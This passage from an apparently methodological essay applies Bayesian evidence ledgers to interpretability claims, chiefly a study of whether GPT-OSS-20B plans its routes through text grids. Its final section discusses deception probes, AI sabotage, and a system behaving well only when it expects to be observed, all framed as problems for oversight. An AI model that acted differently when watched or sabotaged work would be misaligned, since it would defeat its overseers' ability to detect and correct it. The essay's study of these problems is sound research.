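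New data protect against chance matches but do not settle which method to use. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind one language task in GPT-2 Small, varying seven analytic choices among options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit's size and location. Randomly chosen pairs of these claims disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim placed the circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

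Among analyses that used the same sample of prompts, the disagreement was 73%, so most of the disagreement came from the other choices. An investigator who tried many settings and kept the one that indicated search might therefore get the same answer on new prompts. Mahale studied only one model and one task, but the result is another reason to fix the settings in advance.

### When it is legitimate to use a result again

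One result can affect several steps of a calculation without being counted twice. After a first positive test, the probability of search rises from 0.60 to 0.86 under H_G and from 0.10 to 0.31 under H_N. With these new probabilities, a positive result from a second, independent test has a likelihood of 0.71 under H_G and 0.38 under H_N, a Bayes factor of 1.86. The two results together have a Bayes factor of 4.00, as in the table above. The chain rule requires using the first result both to update the odds and to update the probabilities used for the second result.

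Using the new probabilities to score the first test again would count the same evidence twice. The arithmetic would be identical, with another factor of 1.86 and a total of 4.00, but the investigator would have only one test result.

The marker's moves and the activations recorded during them can both count as evidence, as long as the likelihoods assigned to the activations are conditional on the moves.

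### An evidence ledger

Clinical geneticists have written rules for combining overlapping evidence about whether a genetic variant causes disease. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* (Garrett, Durkie and colleagues, 2020) gives each item of evidence that a variant causes disease between one and eight points, and each point multiplies the odds by 2.08. Six points raise a probability of 10% to 90%.

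They also list which items laboratories may combine. For example, computer predictions often take the type of mutation into account, so a laboratory that has both a prediction and the fact that the mutation disables the gene counts only the stronger of the two. Two items based on population data may both count if they come from different sources, or from parts of one database that were separated in advance.

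*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) also recommends that laboratories choose one prediction tool before seeing any results. When a tool's prediction overlaps with evidence from the variant's position in the gene, the paper limits their combined weight to four points. Such rules are useful when nobody has measured the overlap, but keeping only the strongest item can still overstate the evidence. In the stored-route example, three positive results together were weaker evidence than any one of them alone.

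An investigator can keep a similar ledger for a network. The ledger below uses the running example. It assumes that, given the mechanism, errors in the probe-based test are independent of errors in the swap of route scores, and that disabling the activations only repeats the probe-based test.

| Item | Source data | Step where it enters | Conditioned on | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recurrent network trained to reach balloons | Design and training records | Prior odds and probabilities of search | Nothing earlier | Prior odds of 1 |
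| B. Shortest route through a new maze | Unaltered runs, first set of mazes | Behavioural likelihood | A | 1.83 |
| C. Probe-based test reports search | Activations, second set of mazes | Internal likelihood | A, B | 1.97 |
| D. Disabling the same activations disrupts the route | Altered runs, second set of mazes | None, repeats C | A, B, C | 1 |
| E. Swapping two routes' scores changes the route taken | Altered runs, third set of mazes | Internal likelihood | A, B, C | 1.42 |
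| F. The marker's moves after the swap | Same runs as E | None, already in E | A, B, C, E | 1 |
| G. Information persists between moves | Activations, second set of mazes | None, follows from A | A | 1 |

The total Bayes factor is 5.12, which gives H_G a probability of 0.84. If the investigator had entered B at 1.83 and each of the five later items at 2.15, the total would have been 85 and the probability 0.99.

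Items with a factor of 1 stay in the ledger so readers can check the reasons for leaving them out of the product. For example, a reader who thinks disabling the activations is an independent test can change that entry and recalculate, which raises the total from 5.12 to 5.75.

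## A complete comparison for a language model navigating a grid

The whole procedure can be applied to a published experiment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each prompt showed the model a complete grid as text, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for walls, and asked it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six obstacle densities, from open rooms to mazes with no loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination, ran the model ten times on each, and stopped any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. They set the model's reasoning effort to "low"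 because otherwise it would not finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

The researchers made the measurements below but did not compute a Bayes factor. The likelihoods and factors assigned to those measurements are judgements made for this example, and another investigator could reasonably choose different ones.

### A serious rival to planning

Under H_G, the model takes the shortest route to G, with errors that become more common as the route gets harder. H_N needs a rule that could plausibly do about as well, since random moves would be too weak a comparison. A good candidate is to step onto an open square that is nearer to G, counting rows and columns, or onto any other open square if none is nearer. This rule uses the position of G but doesn't take into account which moves will be possible after the next step.

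In an open room, every step nearer to G lies on a shortest route, so the two hypotheses predict the same moves. The model's moves there were 100% optimal, and this result has a Bayes factor of 1. The hypotheses predict different moves only where walls make the shortest route lead away from G at first while a square nearer to G is open.

Mazes contain many such places. Accuracy fell to 84.4% at a density of 0.8 and to 66.6% in the mazes. For comparison, the rule should score somewhat above 50% in mazes. Each step onto an open square makes the remaining route either one step shorter or one step longer. In a dead end close to G, the rule steps out, then straight back in, so half its moves are optimal. It should do better than that overall because it makes some progress before getting stuck and solves some easy mazes.

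An average of 66.6% could mean that a third of the runs were perfect and the rest got stuck at once, or that every run got about halfway. The published averages also put bounds on accuracy for different maze sizes. Accuracy on 7×7 grids averaged 97.3% over the six densities, so accuracy in the 7×7 mazes must have been at least 83.8%, even if it was perfect at the other five densities. The same reasoning gives at least 71.2% in the 9×9 mazes, which leaves an average of at most 59.3% for the three larger sizes.

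The model found its way fairly well in small mazes and did little better than a rule that gets stuck in large ones. A planner with limited capacity would produce this pattern. The rule might too, since routes in small mazes are short and it would often succeed by luck. Probabilities of 0.30 under H_G and 0.20 under H_N seem reasonable, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but any ratio from 0.5 to 4 is defensible.

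Other language models make mistakes similar to the rule's. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, asked three older chat models to write out complete routes through loop-free mazes. The first error was taking a wrong branch at a junction in 59% of failures, misreading which squares were open in 39%, and getting the overall direction wrong in only 1%. A system that steps towards G and ignores the layout would make errors like these, but so would a planner that misjudged where a branch led. The models could also answer separate questions about mazes too large for them to produce a complete route.

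### Rotated grids and useless keys

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance over 300 pairs of grids. This is evidence against a rule such as "prefer to go right". But the serious rival, a rule of stepping nearer to G, works equally well in a rotated grid, so the Bayes factor against it is about 1.

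In a more informative test, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. A model following the simple rule would get stuck at the door. A longer rule could send it to the key first, and the prompt encourages this because it includes the instruction that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. With likelihoods of 0.75 under H_G and 0.30 under H_N, the factor is 2.5.

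When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it, compared with about half if wrong moves were random. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The prompt may also have contributed, since the published version includes an explanation of what keys are for. A planner aiming only for G should ignore a useless key, but a rule that sometimes moves towards keys would not, so this result slightly favours H_N, with a factor of 0.8.

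### What the decoded map shows

The researchers trained probes to read the content of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. (The researchers' poster gives the maximum as 74.7%.)

The map decoded by the probe is imprecise. On 15×15 grids, the poster reports that the probe recognised the goal square 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct. It must therefore have labelled about 12 squares per grid as the goal. Its single best guess was right in 80% of 7×7 grids and 20% of 15×15 grids, although the average error stayed below two squares. The nonlinear probe may also be assembling part of the map itself.

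A decodable map is weak evidence of search. The rule also needs the positions of A and G, and distant walls are the only part of the map that would help a planner but not the rule. The probe recognised 83% of walls on the smallest grids and 67% on the largest. Models can also form maps without pursuing a goal. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes GPT-2 models trained on grid environments, and the one trained only to predict the steps of random walks developed a map-like representation. The probe result might be 1.1 times as probable with search as without, and at most 1.5 times.

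### Would a noisy rule's mistakes also fit the map?

Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. They attribute a substantial fraction of the failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on decoded map |
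|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (mazes) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The 57.9% is an average over the five grid sizes, weighted equally. In the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the figure was 37.4%.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If the decoded map were unrelated to the model's moves, a random direction would be optimal on the map about 25% of the time in a maze, where each square has one best move, and up to 50% of the time in an open room, where there are usually two. The result for mazes is not far above chance, while the results for densities of 0.2 and 0.4 are well above it.

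But the rival rule would also beat chance, because its mistakes are mainly steps towards G when a wall blocks the way further on. Such a step looks optimal if the decoded map has a gap in that wall. On 11×11 grids, the probe recognised 68% of walls. If it misses each wall square independently, a barrier three squares wide has at least one gap 69% of the time. Suppose that three-quarters of the rule's mistakes are steps towards such a barrier, that any gap makes them look optimal, and that a third of its other mistakes look optimal by chance. Then 60% of its mistakes would fit the decoded map, close to the reported average, although the rule does not use a map of distant squares.

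The appendix reports the inverse comparison, which is how often moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. The rate was 86.6% for 7×7 grids and 61.1% for 15×15 grids. It was 100% in open rooms, but only because every move there was right on the true grid. In the mazes it was 60.9%, well above the 37.4% of moves wrong on the true grid that were right on the decoded map. The true grid therefore accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does, so it is risky to treat the decoded map as what the model believes. The researchers suspect that picking a single best position each for A and G discards the model's uncertainty.

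(The paper also has a column for agreement, defined as the share of moves optimal on both maps. At a density of 0 it is 98.6%, although only 94.6% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, so it must measure something else. It does not enter the ledger.)

To allow for uncertainty, the researchers considered the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions for A and G. More moves then counted as optimal than on the true grid. If a move counts whenever it is optimal for at least one candidate, adding candidates can't lower the score. A random move with a 25% chance of fitting each of ten independent candidates would fit at least one of them 94% of the time. Real candidates lie close together, so the increase would be smaller, but it would still occur under either hypothesis. This result therefore adds no evidence to the previous one without a test that scores random moves against the same candidates.

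The whole comparison could favour either a planner with a faulty map or a rule that ignores walls. Its factor for search is 1.0, with a range of 0.7 to 2.

### Planning or predictability?

A third kind of probe was designed to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for uniform guessing. After the model reasoned, it predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

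The second result is weak evidence about planning. According to the paper, the model has usually settled on its move by the end of its written reasoning, so a probe at that point can read the decision regardless of how the model reached it.

Uniform guessing is too weak a baseline for the five-step result because moves tend to repeat. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) found that many models favoured going up and right and got stuck in loops lasting from tens of steps to more than 100. Models trained to reason were less affected, but even an unbiased agent repeats moves when it crosses a room or follows a corridor. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time. If the probe repeated that prediction for all five steps, and the model kept its direction at 65% of steps, all five predictions would be correct 0.415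 × 0.65^4 = 7.4% of the time. Information about the first move alone could therefore be enough to produce the whole result.

The researchers had the probe predict all ten moves at once so that later predictions could not build on earlier ones. The probe could still repeat one move, since each of the ten outputs can read the same direction from the activations. Ma and Rui used a better baseline in their study of rhymes. On ordinary text, they compared their probes with a model that used only token frequencies, and the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead. An equivalent baseline for the grid would predict moves from the first move and the rate at which moves repeat.

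As with the Sokoban probes, the labels were the moves the model made, so the probe's success partly reflects how predictable those moves were. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a probe's accuracy can also depend on its own capacity. Given what the behaviour shows, a factor of 1.2 in favour of search is generous enough, with a range from 0.8 to 2.5.

### What the patches changed

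The researchers also took 7×7 grids and swapped in activations from a grid in which A or G had moved, so that a different move was correct. They swapped activations either at the grid tokens or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers at once did change it, but according to the main text, only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. The output never changed in 144 controls where the correct move was the same in both grids.

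Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Any network that uses the grid should respond to this, so the result has a Bayes factor of 1. Replacing the activations at every layer just before the answer copies in the answer from the other run, which is no more informative.

The failure of single-layer patches is hard to interpret because the other layers still hold information about the original grid, and after reasoning the model can read its choice from its own text. A planner and a rule-follower could therefore both resist the change. The controls show that patching did not disrupt the model, but they do not show that a single-layer patch would have detected search if it were present. The factor is 1.0, with a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

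On the ladder of findings, these results reach only decodable future actions. The patches show that the grid affects the output, but they don't show that a stored plan does.

### The ledger and the posterior

The next table lists the judgements, each conditional on the rows above it. The behavioural factors compare H_G with H_N, and the internal factors compare search with no search.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
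|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour (factor for H_G)** | | | |
| Perfect accuracy in open rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy falls to 66.6% in mazes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Rotating or reflecting grids makes no difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetches key to open door | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Drawn to useless key | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *Behaviour combined* | *0.30* | *3.0* | *24* |
| **Internal results (factor for search)** | | | |
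| Map decodable | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong moves fit decoded map | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Better fit with several candidate positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Future moves decodable | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Single-layer patches fail | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| All-layer patches succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Internal results combined* | *0.45* | *1.32* | *9.0* |

To convert the internal factors into a factor for H_G, the investigator needs the probability of search under each hypothesis, given the behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B can reason in writing, which removes the limit that its number of layers would otherwise place on search, and comparing routes in writing would count as search. But its reasoning effort was low. Suppose the probability of search is 0.5 under H_G and 0.15 under H_N. The middle estimate is then:

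(1.32 × 0.5 + 0.5) / (1.32 × 0.15 + 0.85) = 1.11

The low and high estimates are 0.79 and 2.27. Multiplying by the behavioural factors gives a total Bayes factor of 3.3, with extremes of 0.24 and 55. With even prior odds, the probability of H_G is 0.77, with extremes of 0.19 and 0.98. The extremes occur only if every judgement is wrong in the same direction, so they are much less plausible than the central values.

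Behaviour alone would give H_G a probability of 0.75, so the internal results add only two percentage points. The decoder gets five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, a ratio of about 75. An investigator who treated that ratio as a Bayes factor and multiplied it by the behavioural factor of 3 would put the probability of H_G above 0.99.

### Which judgements matter most

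The next table varies one judgement or group of judgements at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Judgement | Range | Probability of H_G |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1:3 to 3:1 | 0.53–0.91 |
| Accuracy in mazes | 0.5 to 4 | 0.53–0.90 |
| Key and door | 1.2 to 6 | 0.61–0.89 |
| Useless key | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67–0.81 |
| All internal results together | 0.45 to 9.0 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Probability of search under H_G and H_N | 0.3 and 0.3, to 0.8 and 0.05 | 0.75–0.79 |

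Apart from the prior odds, the interpretation of the maze results matters most, more than all the internal results together unless the search probabilities are also extreme. With search probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the internal results could put the probability of H_G anywhere from 0.63 to 0.94.

The most useful next step is therefore to examine individual moves in the mazes. Jiang and colleagues labelled every junction in their mazes with the branch that leads to the goal. An investigator could do the same for GPT-OSS-20B and select junctions where the correct branch leads away from G and a wrong one leads closer to it. Suppose a planner takes the correct branch at 75% of these junctions, and the rule takes it at 15% through random error. Each correct choice then gives a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of H_G, and each wrong choice gives a factor of 0.29.

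With one junction from each of ten mazes, six correct choices would give a factor of 117 and four would give 0.40. This factor would replace the one for average accuracy in mazes, because both describe the same kind of behaviour. The probability of H_G would then be 0.47 with four correct choices and above 0.99 with six. Small and large mazes should have separate entries, since the model may plan in one and fall back on a rule in the other.

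An internal experiment can't change the comparison as much. Even a perfect test for search could favour H_G by a factor of at most 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, which would raise its probability from 0.75 to 0.91. The test would still be worth running to learn how the model chooses its moves. The patches so far changed the position of A or G, which both a planner and the rule use. A better patch would change a distant wall that blocks one route, leaving everything near A the same. If the first move changed, the model would have to be using information that the rule ignores.

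Researchers could test further by applying the criteria that Nainani and colleagues developed for text, suppressing the representation of a turn several steps ahead and checking whether the moves leading up to it also change. They should count each pair of mazes only once, as Ma and Rui did with each pair of prompts, to avoid pseudoreplication.

### Whether internal evidence can persuade others

Another advantage of the junction test is that anyone can look at the maze and see whether the model took the detour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such visible evidence matters a great deal when the claim is that an AI system is dangerous. Redwood Research doubts that a suspicious reading from a deception probe, or a harmful plan decoded by an interpretability method, would convince decision makers to take costly steps such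 as withdrawing the system if nobody could point to an action that people understand to be bad. The doubt applies even to methods with strong theoretical and experimental support.

Internal evidence still has several uses under this argument. Researchers could use it to find an input on which the system does something plainly harmful, though they would have to avoid searching so hard that any model would look bad. If a system had already sabotaged some work, internal evidence could help establish whether it did so deliberately. Staff who trusted the evidence could tighten their own precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a specified result. Redwood Research also acknowledges that internal evidence might be enough if the decoded reasoning reliably predicted what the system did.

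This is a prediction about how people will react, and the post does not test it against cases where decision makers received such evidence. But the grid example gives some reason to take it seriously, because a sceptic could accept the internal factors only by trusting judgements about probes, blurred maps and the probability of search that no one has calibrated on networks with known mechanisms.

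A well-calibrated test should change an investigator's probability by the same amount whether or not it would convince others, such as a regulator. Internal evidence may be especially valuable when a system behaves well only because it expects to be observed.
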